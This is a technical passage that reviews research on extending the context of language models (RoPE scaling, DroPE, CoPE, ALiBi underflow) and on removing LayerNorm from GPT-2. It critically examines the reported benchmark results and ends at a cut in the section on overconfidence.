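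Perplexity barely reflects this lost ability because it averages over all tokens, and most tokens are predictable from the text just before them. Suppose a document of 4,096 tokens ends with a five-digit passkey that appeared once near the beginning, and that each digit is one token. A model that retrieves the passkey predicts its digits with near certainty. A model that has to guess gives each digit a probability of 1/10, for a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ per digit, or 11.5 in total. Averaged over 4,096 tokens, this complete failure adds only 0.003 to the average loss and raises a perplexity of 4.00 to 4.01.

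Real models show similar gaps. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on texts of 8,192 tokens without changing its rotations. Its perplexity on mathematical papers at that length was 2.73, slightly better than the original model's 2.77 at 2,048 tokens. Yet after 10,000 training steps, it could retrieve a passkey from at most 2,560 tokens back, even though a 20 percent success rate was enough to count. With position interpolation, the model could retrieve the passkey across all 8,192 tokens after 200 steps.

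Perplexity can also rise while retrieval stays accurate. Peng and colleagues found that the perplexity of Code Llama 13B, which was built with NTK-aware scaling, rose on texts longer than about 100,000 tokens, but the model still retrieved passkeys accurately at 128,000. They concluded that perplexity may not be a good indicator of whether a model can attend to all of its text.

Liu and colleagues found that speeding up the rotations, by fine-tuning Llama 2 with a much smaller base such as 500, also kept perplexity low on long texts. Every pair of dimensions then completes a full turn during training, so longer texts produce no new angles. Wertheimer and colleagues trained models from scratch on this principle and tested them on RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks such as finding hidden items and counting words. Within the training length of 4,096 tokens, their 1-billion-parameter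 model averaged 16.0, against 39.7 for an ordinary RoPE model. Its average on three common-sense benchmarks was only half a point lower. Fast rotations apparently made it hard to find distant information, which matters little for short questions.

### Does YaRN always work like cropping?

Some models make much better use of the added text. In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used YaRN to stretch Llama 3 8B's context from 8,000 tokens to 64,000, again without fine-tuning. The model's RULER score was 75.8 at 8,000 tokens, 71.1 at 16,000 and 66.8 at 32,000. If it had used only the last 8,000 tokens of a 32,000-token text, it would have missed about three quarters of any evenly spread needles, and its score should have fallen much further. At 64,000 tokens the score collapsed to 12.8, even though the researchers had chosen the stretching factor for that length.

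Wertheimer and colleagues' models also retrieved well with YaRN. At twice the training length, their 1-billion-parameter model found a single needle in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the task version.

Harder tasks explain part of the disagreement. In another experiment, Gelberg and colleagues trained half-billion-parameter models and tested them at twice the training length. With YaRN, the success rate was 17.8 percent when the model had to retrieve needles for several keys, and 14.6 percent when it had to retrieve every needle for one key. Position interpolation scored zero on both. Small models are bad at these kinds of task even within their training length, where the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model of Wertheimer and colleagues scored only 25 and 23 percent. The comparison with cropped text is more informative because it shows what one model gains from the extra tokens.

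The RoPE base may also matter. Llama 3 and the models of Wertheimer and colleagues use a base of 500,000 instead of the older standard of 10,000. As a result, more of their dimension pairs rotate too slowly for further slowing to change any cosine much. This would make scaling less disruptive, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

### The cost on short texts

A fixed scaling factor applies to every text, including those that needed no scaling. Wang and colleagues measured the cost in two models with a native context of 8,000 tokens. The short tasks in the table are the average of seven standard benchmarks, and the tuned models received a light form of fine-tuning on 600 million tokens of books:

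| Model | Version | Short tasks | RULER at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 64.8 | 82.4 |
| | YaRN, untuned | 62.5 | 75.8 |
| | YaRN, tuned | 64.0 | 83.3 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Original | 64.9 | 48.5 |
| | YaRN, untuned | 62.6 | 24.7 |
| | YaRN, tuned | 62.9 | 33.8 |

Both models lost about two points on the short tasks. On RULER, the same edit lowered Llama's score by 8 percent and SmolLM2's by half. Fine-tuning restored Llama's retrieval but only partly restored SmolLM2's. The researchers didn't train an unscaled copy on the same books, so the books may account for some of the change in the tuned models.

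*AdaRoPE* attributes part of the cost to treating all heads alike. One way to see how heads differ is to calculate how many tokens a head effectively attends to:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

where the $a_i$ are its attention weights. If the weight is spread evenly over 100 tokens, $\mathcal{E}$ is 100, and if it is all on one token, $\mathcal{E}$ is 1. In Llama 3 8B, Wang and colleagues found a head in the first layer whose value grew to several hundred as the text grew longer, and a head near the end whose value stayed between 1 and 2.

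Their method starts from YaRN and learns a separate attention scale for each head, and separate rotation speeds for each head or each group of heads that share keys. Training on just 100 long texts with every other weight frozen raised Llama's RULER score from 75.8 to 82.1 at 8,000 tokens, nearly the original level, and from 12.8 to 51.9 at 64,000. Much of Llama's lost retrieval therefore came from badly chosen speeds and scales. But its average on short tasks rose only from 62.5 to 63.1. SmolLM2's RULER score improved much less than Llama's, from 24.7 to 30.1 at 8,000 tokens.

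Older results show larger losses at larger stretching factors. Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B after position interpolation and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 76.1 percent to 73.2 at a factor of 4, 69.8 at 8 and 64.7 at 16. Scores on other benchmarks fell less. The researchers suggest that BoolQ depends on close attention to word order, which would fit damage to the fast pairs. The training data also mattered, since fine-tuning on a different collection of texts gave 75.5 percent at a factor of 4.

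YaRN did better in the tests by Peng and colleagues, but their claim that it has "no downsides" is too strong. After fine-tuning with YaRN at a factor of 16, LLaMA 7B scored 30.0 on MMLU, down from 35.7. Guessing gives about 25 on this four-choice exam, so the model lost roughly half of its advantage over chance. With position interpolation it scored 25.9, hardly better than guessing. Llama 2's scores fell less at the same factor, from 43.8 to 42.5 for the 7B version and from 55.8 to 52.8 for the 13B version.

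There is a simple way to spare short texts. Peng and colleagues describe dynamic scaling, which recalculates the factor for the current text:

$$f = \max\left(1,\; \frac{\text{current length}}{\text{training length}}\right)$$

Up to the training length, the stretching factor is 1 and the model is unedited. Beyond that length, the factor grows with the text. This complicates generation because programs normally store the keys of earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. When the factor changes, every stored key needs a different rotation, so the program has to store the keys unrotated and rotate them again each time.

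Some software can't adjust the scaling factor to the length of the text. The Qwen developers warn about this in their model card for QwQ-32B, part of which appears in *remove part about long context modifications*, an edit proposed by the Hugging Face user nbroad. They recommend YaRN for inputs longer than 32,768 tokens, with a factor of 4 as their example, but note that vLLM, a popular program for running models, supports only a constant factor, "potentially impacting performance on shorter texts".

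### Why did "Frayed RoPE" find no major penalty?

Wertheimer and colleagues reported that YaRN caused no major drop in performance at the training length of 4,096 tokens, which seems to contradict *AdaRoPE*. Fine-tuning can't explain the difference, because neither comparison involved it, but it does explain why tuned models such as Llama 3 can look undamaged.

The RULER result for the 1-billion-parameter model probably doesn't test scaling. The model's scores with and without YaRN are identical to the last decimal on 12 of 13 tasks. Scaling would almost certainly have changed some of those scores, so the scaling factor was probably 1, as it can be in dynamic scaling.

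The 3-billion-parameter model did change. Its RULER average fell only from 46.2 to 43.9, but individual tasks moved a lot:

| Task at 4,096 tokens | Ordinary RoPE | YaRN |
|---|---|---|
| Find all needles for one key | 39.6 | 64.3 |
| Find needles for several keys | 53.6 | 38.6 |
| Find the most common words | 41.3 | 14.7 |
| Average of 13 tasks | 46.2 | 43.9 |

Large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On LongBench, which uses more realistic tasks such as answering questions about documents, the same model's average score fell from 18.6 to 15.9, and its code completion score fell from 37.3 to 26.5.

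The remaining difference plausibly comes from the extension factor and the model. Wertheimer and colleagues extended their models at most fourfold in this comparison, while Wang and colleagues used a factor of 8, and the perplexities for LLaMA 7B show that the damage grows with the factor. The model clearly matters too, since the same edit harmed SmolLM2 much more than Llama 3. These results don't show which property of SmolLM2 made it so fragile.

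### Reasoning and retrieval fail in different ways

An average can also combine tasks with opposite requirements for RoPE. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two ways an attention head can fail on long texts.

In semantic reversal, a change of distance alone makes an attention head score the wrong token higher. Suppose a query for "country" gives "France" a higher score than "chair" when both are at distance 0. If $S_A(m)$ and $S_B(m)$ are the scores of "France" and "chair" at distance $m$, a reversal occurs wherever $S_A(m) < S_B(m)$. The researchers measure the share of distances at which this happens.

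In positional insensitivity, moving a key by one token barely changes its score, so the head can't tell neighbouring positions apart. They measure this with

$$g(m) = \frac{|S(m+1)-S(m)|}{U}$$

where $U$ is the overall strength of the match between query and key across all coordinate pairs.

Fast pairs help separate neighbouring positions, but over long distances their contributions fluctuate almost like random noise, which can reverse a preference between two keys. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is a text length beyond which a given comparison between two keys must either fail to separate neighbouring positions or reverse the preference.

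Their diagnostic tool, RoPE Profiler, saves queries and keys while a model takes an ordinary benchmark, then calculates what the attention scores would have been at other distances. They ran it on 49 task settings with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reasoning tasks were relatively prone to semantic reversal, and multi-key needle retrieval tasks to positional insensitivity. Task rankings were similar across the two models, with a correlation of 0.66. However, three tasks that require finding the item next to a given one were the most prone to reversal in Qwen but ranked between 34th and 38th in Llama.

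The rankings are relative, so they don't show that reversal causes most reasoning errors. To test the diagnosis, the researchers weakened or froze the fast pairs in selected heads for the tasks prone to reversal and strengthened them for the others. Accuracy rose on 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen, by up to 20 points, and on 32 for Llama, by up to 25. These figures overstate what a user could expect, because the researchers tried several strengths for each task and reported the best result on the same examples.

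The main experiments don't compare a model before and after its context was stretched. In theory, moving an aligned key from distance 0 to distance 1 changes the fastest pair's contribution by 0.46 at full speed, but by only 0.12 at half speed. Position interpolation should therefore make neighbouring positions harder to distinguish, while YaRN should do less of this harm because it leaves the fast pairs unchanged. The BoolQ results are consistent with this.

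### Honesty, refusal and calibration

A model that can't retrieve distant facts might also fail to follow an instruction from the start of a long conversation, including a safety instruction. The scaling experiments measured perplexity, retrieval and task accuracy, so they don't rule this out. They also didn't measure calibration error or whether scaled models still refuse harmful requests. Most of the experiments used base models, which aren't trained to refuse, so they couldn't have shown a change in refusals.

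Only Peng and colleagues report a result that bears on honesty, from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. After YaRN and fine-tuning at a factor of 16, LLaMA 7B's score rose from 34.3 to 35.1 and Llama 2 7B's fell from 39.0 to 38.2. At a factor of 32, Llama 2 7B scored 37.3. These changes are small and go in both directions, and the questions are short, so the results are weak evidence about honesty in the long conversations for which engineers stretch the context.

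## Can positional encodings be removed or altered without harm?

Slowing RoPE's rotations changes angles that a model has already learned to use. Gelberg and colleagues avoid this by deleting RoPE from the trained model, a method they call DroPE. After enough retraining, the model does about as well as before on short benchmarks and finds distant facts better than a model whose rotations were slowed.

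### How can a model tell word order without RoPE?

The causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, is enough to reveal word order. In "dog bites man", the token "bites" can attend to "dog" but not to "man", and in "man bites dog" the reverse is true. The vector for "bites" therefore differs between the two sentences after the first attention layer, and later layers can use the difference.

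A head can even compute positions. Suppose it spreads its attention evenly, and the marker at the start of the text has the value 1 in a channel where every other token has 0. The head's output in that channel at position $i$ is then $1/i$, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and so on. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved in 2023 that the first attention layer can recover exact positions without any positional encoding, and that later layers can reproduce the usual encodings. In this example, the outputs at neighboring positions become nearly equal far into a text, and those at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only about a millionth.

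### Deleting RoPE from a trained model

DroPE has three steps:

1. Train the model with RoPE in the usual way.
2. Remove the rotations from every layer, so that attention compares the plain queries and keys.
3. Recalibrate the model by training it a little longer on texts of the original length.

Gelberg and colleagues removed the positional encodings from SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model already trained on 600 billion tokens, and then recalibrated it without using long texts. After fewer than 5 billion tokens of recalibration, the model had regained over 95 percent of its average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

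That percentage slightly overstates the recovery because it includes points a model would get by guessing. Guessing would score about 33 on these six tests, and the original SmolLM averaged 53.1. A model that scores 95 percent of the original's average has regained about 87 percent of its advantage over guessing.

Longer recalibration closed the gap completely. SmolLM ended at 53.4, and a 1.7-billion-parameter version went from 60.3 to 60.6. But the small model's recalibration runs used 30 to 120 billion tokens, and Gelberg and colleagues compared the result with the original model, which had no extra training. A copy that kept RoPE and received the same training might have improved more. The comparison is fairer for their half-billion-parameter model, which matched a RoPE model after equal training.

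The SmolLM runs also added QK-normalization, which rescales queries and keys before attention compares them. At the highest of three learning rates, recalibration without it became unstable and ended at a loss of 6.33, compared with 2.50 with it. At the two lower rates, the model did slightly better without it. DroPE therefore needs QK-normalization only for the fastest recalibration.

On long texts, DroPE clearly beat YaRN at finding a single needle, and its lead grew with length. These are the results for the small SmolLM, whose training length was 2,048 tokens:

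| Test | YaRN | DroPE |
|---|---|---|
| Needle, 2 times the training length | 48.3 | 74.9 |
| Needle, 4 times | 25.6 | 55.0 |
| Needle, 8 times | 12.2 | 52.2 |
| Four selected LongBench tasks, average | 12.9 | 19.4 |
| All LongBench tasks, average | 13.1 | 13.8 |

The last two rows show that the size of DroPE's lead depended heavily on the choice of tasks. DroPE led by 6.5 points on the four tasks that the researchers highlighted but by less than one point on the full benchmark. On one of the four, which tested question answering about documents, DroPE scored slightly below YaRN on texts of up to 4,000 tokens (32.8 against 34.0) and well above it on texts of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens (30.1 against 20.1).

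Llama 2 7B, the largest model edited, was recalibrated on 20 billion tokens. It then averaged 26.1 on three LongBench tasks, compared with 20.0 for the unedited model, 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling and 19.1 with YaRN. Much of the gain came from summarizing government reports. The short benchmarks were run only on the two SmolLM models, so the Llama result doesn't show whether the edit hurt its performance on ordinary texts.

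These comparisons favour DroPE in one respect, because the scaled models had no further training. Gelberg and colleagues also sharpened the DroPE models' attention for longer texts, by an amount they tuned on held-out text of the target length. At twice the training length, they multiplied the attention logits by 1.07 in SmolLM and by 1.29 in the half-billion-parameter model. YaRN also adjusts attention, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but deleting RoPE wasn't the only change to the DroPE models.

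The edited models were again base models. The tests cover perplexity, multiple-choice knowledge and reasoning, long-document tasks and retrieval, but not calibration, honesty, instruction following or refusal of harmful requests. They also don't isolate sensitivity to word order, which RoPE supplies, so a model could plausibly keep its benchmark scores while making more mistakes about which of two similar events came first.

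### Why not leave RoPE out from the start?

If a finished model can do without RoPE, it might seem wasteful to train with it. But models that never have it learn less well. Gelberg and colleagues removed RoPE at different points in a run of 16,000 steps and measured perplexity at the end:

| RoPE removed at step | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23.77 |
| 8,000 | 22.42 |
| 14,000 | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

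Their explanation starts with a text that repeats one token. Without RoPE, each head computes the same query and the same key at every position, so it spreads its attention evenly. The causal mask provides no information about position either, because the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. The gradients for the query and key matrices are exactly zero, so the model can't learn from such a text to attend to, say, the previous token.

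An untrained model treats ordinary text in much the same way, because its embeddings start as small random numbers and all tokens look nearly alike. This near-uniformity provably persists through the layers, which keeps the gradients for positional patterns small. RoPE avoids the problem because, from the first training step, it makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. In measurements on untrained models, these gradients were much larger with RoPE, especially in the deeper layers.

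The proof applies only to the start of training, so it can't fully explain why the gap lasts. But the gap itself is well supported. Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, trained otherwise identical models with different positional encodings or none. At 1 billion parameters, the model without any encoding had a perplexity of 21.0 near the end of its training window, while the others had 17.2 to 17.5. They found that this disadvantage shrinks as models grow.

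Their model without an encoding broke down on texts longer than its training window, which seems to contradict DroPE's success on such texts. One plausible reason for the difference is that Gelberg and colleagues sharpened attention. In a longer text, a head's attention is spread over more tokens, and a model with no positional encoding can't use distance to exclude any of them. It may also help that a DroPE model learns its attention patterns with RoPE before RoPE is removed. Neither study tests these explanations against each other.

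### DroPE in a 120-billion-parameter model

*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) reports the largest use of DroPE so far, in the model LightningLM. Shravan built LightningLM in stages, enlarging a trained model of about 2 billion parameters to 5, 9 and finally 120 billion. Shravan deleted the positional encodings at the 9-billion stage, so the 120-billion model inherited the change.

Deleting RoPE raised training loss by about 0.12, equivalent to a 13 percent rise in perplexity, but the loss quickly recovered. Shravan ran no standard benchmarks and trained no copy that kept RoPE, so the final model's good loss doesn't show that the deletion was harmless.

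The edit was meant to let the model handle much longer texts, but this remains a plan. The model trained on sequences of at most 8,000 tokens. Shravan extrapolates from the results of Gelberg and colleagues that it could handle 64,000 tokens, or perhaps 640,000, and labels this theoretical.

LightningLM is also an easier case for removing RoPE than an ordinary transformer. Three quarters of its layers replace standard attention with a recurrence, which reads the tokens one at a time and updates a running state. These layers process tokens in order even without RoPE. If they supplied most of the information about order, we would expect removing RoPE to cause a small, brief rise in loss.

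Shravan deleted RoPE before annealing, the phase of very small weight updates that usually ends training. Shravan argues that a model that loses RoPE after annealing must either recover slowly with small updates or return to larger ones and lose the benefit of annealing. The argument is reasonable, but Shravan didn't test the opposite order.

### Removing only the slow rotations

A less drastic option is to keep the fast rotations, which mark exact positions, and change only the slow ones, which produce unfamiliar angles on long texts. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, do this gradually. They leave each pair alone if its speed $\omega$ is at least $\omega_{\text{start}}$, and give every slower pair the weight

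$$w(\omega) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{\omega_{\text{start}}-\omega}{\omega_{\text{start}}-\omega_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

where $\omega_{\min}$ is the speed of the slowest pair. The weight falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the pairs get slower, and the researchers apply it by changing the RoPE speeds the model starts with. In Llama 3 8B they softened the slowest 20 of the 64 pairs. By the formula, pairs 45, 47 and 50 have weights of 0.88, 0.45 and 0.11, and the last pair has a weight of 0.

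They argue that the gradual change matters. Stopping a whole band of rotations abruptly, or "hard clipping", should add ripples to the attention scores, so that some distant tokens get more attention than they deserve. To test this, they trained three versions of Llama 3 8B on the same 20 billion tokens of long-text data and 1 billion tokens of chat. The table gives average scores on HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks such as summarizing and answering questions:

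| Version | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 55.7 | 52.9 | 44.3 | 14.4 |
| Hard clipping | 54.8 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 18.2 |
| Soft clipping (CoPE) | 58.1 | 58.7 | 52.7 | 28.5 |

The training texts had at most 64,000 tokens, and all three versions also used YaRN on longer texts. CoPE had the best average at every length, but more than two thirds of its gain at 64,000 tokens came from summarization, where the score rose from 11.1 to 30.9. Scores for recalling planted facts and for answering from retrieved documents rose by less than half a point.

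On five short benchmarks, including MMLU and grade-school mathematics, the three versions differed by less than one point. Clipping therefore seems to do little harm to ordinary abilities when the model trains on billions of tokens afterwards. Li and colleagues didn't test clipping without that training.

The evidence against hard clipping is weaker. Hard clipping performed one or two points worse than ordinary RoPE within the training length but better beyond it. Lévy and colleagues tested a similar method, HoPE, which stops every rotation that doesn't complete a turn during training. Their 1-billion-parameter HoPE model matched ordinary RoPE within the 4,096-token training window. Between positions 8,000 and 16,000, its perplexity stayed near 19, while the better of two RoPE models exceeded 450. They trained these models from scratch, so the weights never had to adjust to losing a rotation,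 but the results show that a model can work well with an abrupt cutoff.

### Rounding errors in RoPE

A positional encoding can also change unintentionally. Engineers commonly train large models in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by keeping only eight significant binary digits. With RoPE, this rounding makes attention scores depend slightly on the tokens' absolute positions and not only on the distance between them.

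If a coordinate pair rotates by 1 radian per token, and its query and key vectors are both (1, 0) before rotation, its contribution to the attention score for neighbouring tokens should always be $\cos 1$, or 0.5403. Rounding the rotated coordinates to bfloat16 changes the contribution to 0.5391 for positions 0 and 1, but 0.5401 for positions 1 and 2. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) identifies this dependence on absolute position as a problem for training on long texts.

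### A distance penalty that rounds to zero

Rounding has a more dramatic effect on ALiBi, an alternative to RoPE that subtracts a penalty from each attention logit in proportion to distance:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m\,(i-j)$$

The slope $m$ is fixed and differs between heads. In the smallest BLOOM model, which has 16 heads per layer, the slopes run from 0.71 down to 0.004. Softmax then takes the exponential of each logit. When the penalty is large enough, the result underflows, meaning that it is too small for the number format to represent and the computer stores zero.

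Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, calculated that if the penalty alone determines the logit, 35.6 percent of the attention entries are exactly zero for a token at position 2,048 in such a 16-head model. They measured a similar pattern in the pretrained models BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT.

Their figures mix two thresholds. In bfloat16 the exponential becomes zero at about −92.19, and the 35.6 percent matches this value. But the distances they list for each head match −87.34, below which numbers lose precision but are not yet zero. That threshold implies that BLOOM's steepest head starts to lose tokens at a distance of 124, but the true cutoff is 131. Using −87.34 throughout would raise the share of zeros only to 36.6 percent, so the inconsistency barely affects the argument.

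Schröder and colleagues tested whether the zeros do harm by training 148-million-parameter models from scratch, with five runs per design. One design kept the penalty from going below −87, so that it could not cause underflow. Others replaced the distance with its logarithm, $\ln(i-j+1)$, so that a distance of 2,000 counts as 7.6. Some of these also used new slopes chosen to suit the logarithm. The last design added soft capping, which smoothly limits the content part of each logit to between −50 and 50.

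The scores below summarize retrieval accuracy at distances beyond the 2,048-token training length, where 1 is perfect:

| Design | Passkey | One needle | One of several needles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ALiBi | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Clamped penalty | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Log distance, default slopes | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Log distance, chosen slopes | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Log distance, chosen slopes, soft capping | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

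Clamping made no real difference. The small rise in passkey retrieval is well within the variation between runs, and scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. This is because clamping replaces a weight of zero with one of about $10^{-38}$, and even 2,000 tokens with that weight contribute nothing noticeable. A head with a slope of 0.71 also gives distant tokens almost no weight long before underflow. At a distance of 20, the penalty cuts a token's weight to less than a millionth of what it would otherwise be.

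Schröder and colleagues suggest that underflow might matter more during training, since a weight of exactly zero passes back no gradient. But their clamped models didn't have this problem during training and did no better, so the effect must be very small, at least at this size.

Changing the penalty itself had a large effect, as the last two rows show. Soft capping improved passkey retrieval but slightly lowered both needle scores, so the best design depends on the task. Ordinary benchmark scores changed by at most about one point under any of these designs, so they would not have revealed the improvement. All these models were trained with their penalties from the start, so the results don't show that an engineer could safely swap the formula in an already trained ALiBi model.

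Falcon-RW and MPT retrieved passkeys perfectly within their training length despite the zeros, so a visible fault inside a network need not harm its behaviour. To find out whether a fault matters, researchers can repair only that fault, as clamping does, and see whether behaviour changes.

Avoiding underflow by making ALiBi's slopes gentler can make a model worse. When Schröder and colleagues chose slopes so gentle that almost no underflow occurred within the training length, the score for finding one needle within that length fell from 0.65 to 0.46. In their ordinary ALiBi models, switching off the steepest head in each layer, which has the most zeros, reduced passkey retrieval within the training length from 0.80 to 0.00. Switching off the middle head reduced it only to 0.75.

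## What happens when LayerNorm is removed from a language model?

GPT-2, a family of models from 2019 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, can predict ordinary web text almost as well after every LayerNorm is removed, with a little more training. But the removal has some side-effects that the average loss doesn't show. The largest edited model predicts a few texts extremely badly, and a medium-sized one became overconfident in its predictions.

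Researchers removed LayerNorm to simplify analysis. With LayerNorm in place, anything one component writes to the residual stream changes the divisor $\sigma$, which slightly alters what all later components read.

### Replacing the divisor with a constant

The edited layer divides every token's vector by the same constant, $\bar\sigma$:

$$\text{edited LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

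Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this to GPT-2 Small. The idea relied on an earlier observation that $\sigma$ is similar for most tokens. It is much larger for the first token of a text and for the marker that separates documents, so these had a constant of their own at first. The procedure was:

1. Fine-tune the intact model for about 200 steps.
2. Fix the divisor in one layer, train for a few steps, and move on to the next layer.
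3. In each attention layer, fix the divisor for the queries and keys before the one for the values, which is more sensitive.
4. Remove the special constants.

The whole run used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one graphics processor.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. In GPT-2 XL, the largest, they made 145 separate removals over about 670 training steps. The average $\sigma$ drifts during training, so they kept updating it and froze it for each layer only at the moment of removal. They also added an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty during training:

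$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\cdot\text{average of }(\sigma_t-\hat\sigma)^2$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token $t$'s vector just before the final normalization, $\hat\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma_t$ over ordinary tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes all tokens, including the first, towards the same scale, so that one constant can work for all of them. An early version without the penalty worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models.

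### Why does removing every layer at once fail?

When Heimersheim fixed all the divisors at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8.

The likely cause is a mismatch between the constant and the true $\sigma$. Suppose the constant is 20 percent too small for a group of tokens. Ignoring biases, their queries and keys are then 25 percent too large, and the attention logits, which multiply the two, are 56 percent too large. In an intact network, the next LayerNorm would at least return the vectors to their usual size. With every divisor fixed, each block passes its distorted output to the next without this correction. The mismatch is worst for the first token, whose vector in GPT-2 Medium grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens.

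If LayerNorms are removed one at a time, the remaining ones limit the damage while the weights adjust. The loss still jumps after some removals, occasionally to about 20, but then recovers. In one run, Heimersheim removed many LayerNorms at once early on, and the loss on web text never fell below 3.1, compared with 3.0 in the best run.

The suddenness of the change seems to matter more than the number of layers. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed all the layers together but did it gradually. They blended each LayerNorm with a fixed rescaling,

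$$g\cdot\text{LayerNorm}(x) + (1-g)\cdot\text{fixed rescaling of }x$$

and lowered $g$ from 1 to 0 in every layer at the same time. In GPT-2 Small this took only 75 training steps, and the edited model did slightly better than the one Baroni and colleagues had made layer by layer.

### The cost in average loss

Baroni and colleagues compared each edited model with its original and with a control, a copy that kept LayerNorm and had the same number of fine-tuning steps. They measured the losses on OpenWebText, the collection they used for fine-tuning, and on a filtered version of The Pile, a more varied collection that includes source code and legal documents:

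| GPT-2 size | Web text: original | Control | Edited | Filtered Pile: original | Control | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 | 2.79 | 2.81 | 2.88 |
| Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.54 | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 2.43 | 2.51 | 2.52 |
| XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

On web text, every edited model has a lower loss than its original because it was fine-tuned on similar text. Compared with the fine-tuned controls, removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.01 to 0.07. On the filtered Pile, every edited model has a higher loss than its original, but the edit is not always the main cause. In GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning alone accounts for about nine tenths of the increase.

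The gap between the edited models and the controls stayed roughly constant with longer training, although Baroni and colleagues had expected it to close. They concluded that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit that more fine-tuning can't replace.

Heimersheim estimated that a loss difference of 0.05 is like having a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, Heimersheim's best edited model scored 29.5 percent and the control scored 30.0. Guessing gives 25 percent, so GPT-2 Small has little skill on this test to lose, and the result is weak evidence about whether removing LayerNorm harms the model.

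### Three texts that broke GPT-2 XL

On the unfiltered Pile, the edited GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130.22, compared with 2.44 for the original and 2.47 for the control. But the edited and original models behave alike on almost every token. Their median losses were 1.09 and 1.01, respectively, and the ranges covering 99.9 percent of their losses ended at 48.6 and 43.0.

Baroni and colleagues traced the huge mean loss to three of the 10,000 text samples in the test, which make up 0.03 percent of its roughly 10.2 million tokens. To raise the mean by 128, the tokens in these samples need an average loss of more than 400,000, and the published token-by-token losses reach that scale.

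One of the three documents is a court opinion, and the other two contain program code. The model fails in stages on each. In a file from a Bitcoin program, a tab after a line break gives a loss of 51, then the loss returns to ordinary values for the next few tokens. Later in the file, at the brackets in "func init()", the loss jumps from 11 to about 600,000 and then stays in the thousands or higher. In a C++ file, tabs repeatedly give losses above 30 before a pair of underscores gives a loss of 1.7 million. In the court opinion, the model first fails at a form feed, an invisible character that marks a new page.

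The researchers' processed version of OpenWebText contained no tabs or form feeds, so the model encountered none while it was adapting to the loss of LayerNorm. But an unfamiliar character isn't enough to cause the failure. A million samples from The Pile contain 4.3 million tabs, so many of the 10,000 test samples must have included some, and the model failed on only three.

An intact LayerNorm would make losses this large impossible. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 channels, so before the learned scales $\gamma$ apply, the final LayerNorm always produces a vector of length $\sqrt{1600}=40$. This limits the size of every logit, whatever the text. A constant divisor sets no such limit, so a vector a thousand times too long produces logits a thousand times too large. The damage probably persists because later tokens attend to the tokens with oversized vectors and take in their values, and no later layer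 shrinks the result.

The filtered Pile leaves out every sample containing a token missing from OpenWebText. This makes the averages easier to interpret but also removes the inputs most likely to expose the fault.

The failure also depends on how the edit is made. Kanavalau and colleagues tested their gradually edited versions of GPT-2 XL on the same collections:

| Version of GPT-2 XL | The Pile | Filtered Pile |
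|---|---|---|
| Control with LayerNorm | 2.47 | 2.38 |
| Layer-by-layer removal (Baroni and colleagues) | 130.22 | 2.40 |
| Gradual removal of every LayerNorm | 2.65 | 2.40 |
| Gradual removal, final LayerNorm kept | 2.53 | 2.38 |

Removing LayerNorm gradually avoided the catastrophic failure, but the models still had some trouble with unfamiliar text. Removing every LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.18 on the full Pile and by only 0.02 on the filtered version. A new kind of text could still break these models, and the researchers say that robustness to outliers and to changes in the data remains an open question.

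### Overconfidence

Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium lowered the average entropy of its predictions from 2.86 to 2.53, which is like narrowing an even choice among 17 tokens to one among 13. Calibration error rose to 0.034.

The paper gives the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019. The reported confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, and the original GPT-2 XL has a similar error of 0.022. If so, the error slightly less than doubled, whereas the printed figure would imply an eighteenfold increase.

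These figures compare the edited model with the original and not with the control, so they can't show how much of the change came from fine-tuning. The results for GPT-2 XL include all three versions:

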